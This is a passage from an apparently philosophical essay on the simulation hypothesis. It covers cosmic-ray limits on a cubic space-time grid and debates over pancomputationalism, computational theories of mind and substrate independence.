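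where $b$ is the spacing and $k_x$, $k_y$ and $k_z$ are the momentum along each axis. If the particle's total momentum is $1/b$, its energy works out at about $0.925/b$ when it travels along an axis and $0.950/b$ when it travels diagonally across the cube. The difference is nearly 3 per cent. At a hundredth of that momentum, it falls to about three parts in a million. Slow particles would hardly notice the grid, so the best place to look for it is among the most energetic particles we can find.

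Cosmic-ray protons above a certain energy collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space and lose energy, so few of them reach us. This is the Greisen–Zatsepin–Kuzmin cut-off. Beane and colleagues put it near $6 \times 10^{20}$ electronvolts, while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives about $5 \times 10^{19}$. A grid whose neighbouring points are a distance $b$ apart would impose its own maximum energy of roughly $1/b$. Observed cosmic rays reach energies close to the expected cut-off, so $1/b$ has to be at least about $10^{20}$ electronvolts, or $10^{11}$ GeV. The disagreement about the cut-off doesn't matter much for such a rough estimate. Neighbouring points can therefore be no more than about $10^{-27}$ metres apart.

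If the spacing were close to this limit, the highest-energy cosmic rays would favour certain directions in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. At a much smaller spacing, the microwave radiation would stop the protons before the grid affected them, hiding the pattern. Fredkin's suggested cells, $10^{-33}$ centimetres across, are about a hundred million times smaller than the limit, so this test cannot rule out his hypothesis.

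The calculation assumes a fixed cubic grid and a classical computer. It also assumes that protons, which have parts, obey the same kind of formula as simple particles. Beane and colleagues supposed that the simulators modelled matter with one of the known methods that need the least computation, without the corrections that physicists now often add. They derived two other limits from precise measurements of electrons and their heavier relatives, muons. Those limits depend strongly on the method used for matter and are hundreds or thousands of times weaker than the cosmic-ray limit. The cosmic-ray limit depends less on the method, because the maximum energy comes from the grid itself. They expected grids of other shapes to leave patterns too, but didn't calculate them. Nobody yet has a satisfactory method for simulating gravity or the weak nuclear force on a grid.

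A base-level grid with the same rule and nothing beneath it would leave the same pattern as the simulated universes the paper discusses. Finding that pattern would be remarkable evidence that space is discrete, but it wouldn't show whether a deeper computer was running the grid.

### Which computation is the mind?

If the evidence came in and physicists agreed that everything computes, "the mind is a computation" would be true but no more informative than "the mind is a physical process", because stomachs and rocks would be computations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the natural reply, that the explanation comes from the particular computation. A rock and a laptop would both compute, but the difference between their computations would explain why only the laptop can sort a list of names. A computationalist would likewise have to say which computation makes a system thirsty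 and why a stomach doesn't carry it out. Global workspace theory is an attempt to do this, and its success doesn't depend on whether rocks compute.

Like the gate that computed both AND and OR, a brain may carry out several computations at once. Someone who thinks everything computes can accept them all and look for the one that matters to consciousness. Or she can say that the brain's real computation is the one at the base level, and that the others are just summaries of it. Piccinini and Anderson take the second option in their definition of the view.

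Identifying a thing's nature with its base-level computation is awkward for anyone who also thinks computers could be conscious. A brain and a laptop that simulates it share a program, but that program is a summary of their base-level computations, which are as different as nerve cells and silicon. On this view, the brain and the laptop have different natures, and their shared program looks much less important.

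### Living tissue in a world of bits

A biological naturalist can accept strong pancomputationalism and still reject substrate independence. In the notation from the simulated calculator, substrate independence implies that whether a system is conscious depends on its full physical state $s$ only through some algorithmic state $g(s)$. Strong pancomputationalism is the claim that $s$ is itself a computational state, which leaves open how much of $s$ matters to consciousness. A neuron and a chip can have the same $g(s)$ and differ in countless base-level bits, and the naturalist can say that consciousness depends on a pattern in those bits that only living tissue has.

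Substrate independence doesn't require digital physics either. Someone who believes that space is continuous and that matter isn't computational can still think that silicon chips could replace neurons without any loss of experience. Chalmers uses the case of Joe to argue for that conclusion without assuming digital physics. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he also treats substrate independence as a substantive assumption. He criticises Bostrom for building it into the simulation argument, and lists the impossibility of conscious simulated people among the reasons why most humanlike beings might not be simulated.

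Digital physics also would not settle the dispute over replacing neurons. Godfrey-Smith thinks the main reasons people give for substrate neutrality are bad, and he and Chalmers would have just as much to disagree about if matter turned out to be made of bits.

The endless series is the exception, because if every world runs on a computer in a deeper one, our own neurons are encoded states too. A naturalist who says that encoded neurons can't produce feelings would have to conclude that we don't feel anything, unless our minds lie outside the simulation, as Neo's does. It wouldn't help her to require only that neurons be at the base level of their own world. The neurons of the simulated woman with appendicitis meet that condition, so the woman would be in pain too, and pain can't be real in her world and unreal in ours. The naturalist would also have no evidence that the deeper computers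 have some power that our laptops lack. She would do better to reject the endless series, although she would then be treating the fact that we feel pain as evidence that no computer is running the universe, which is odd.
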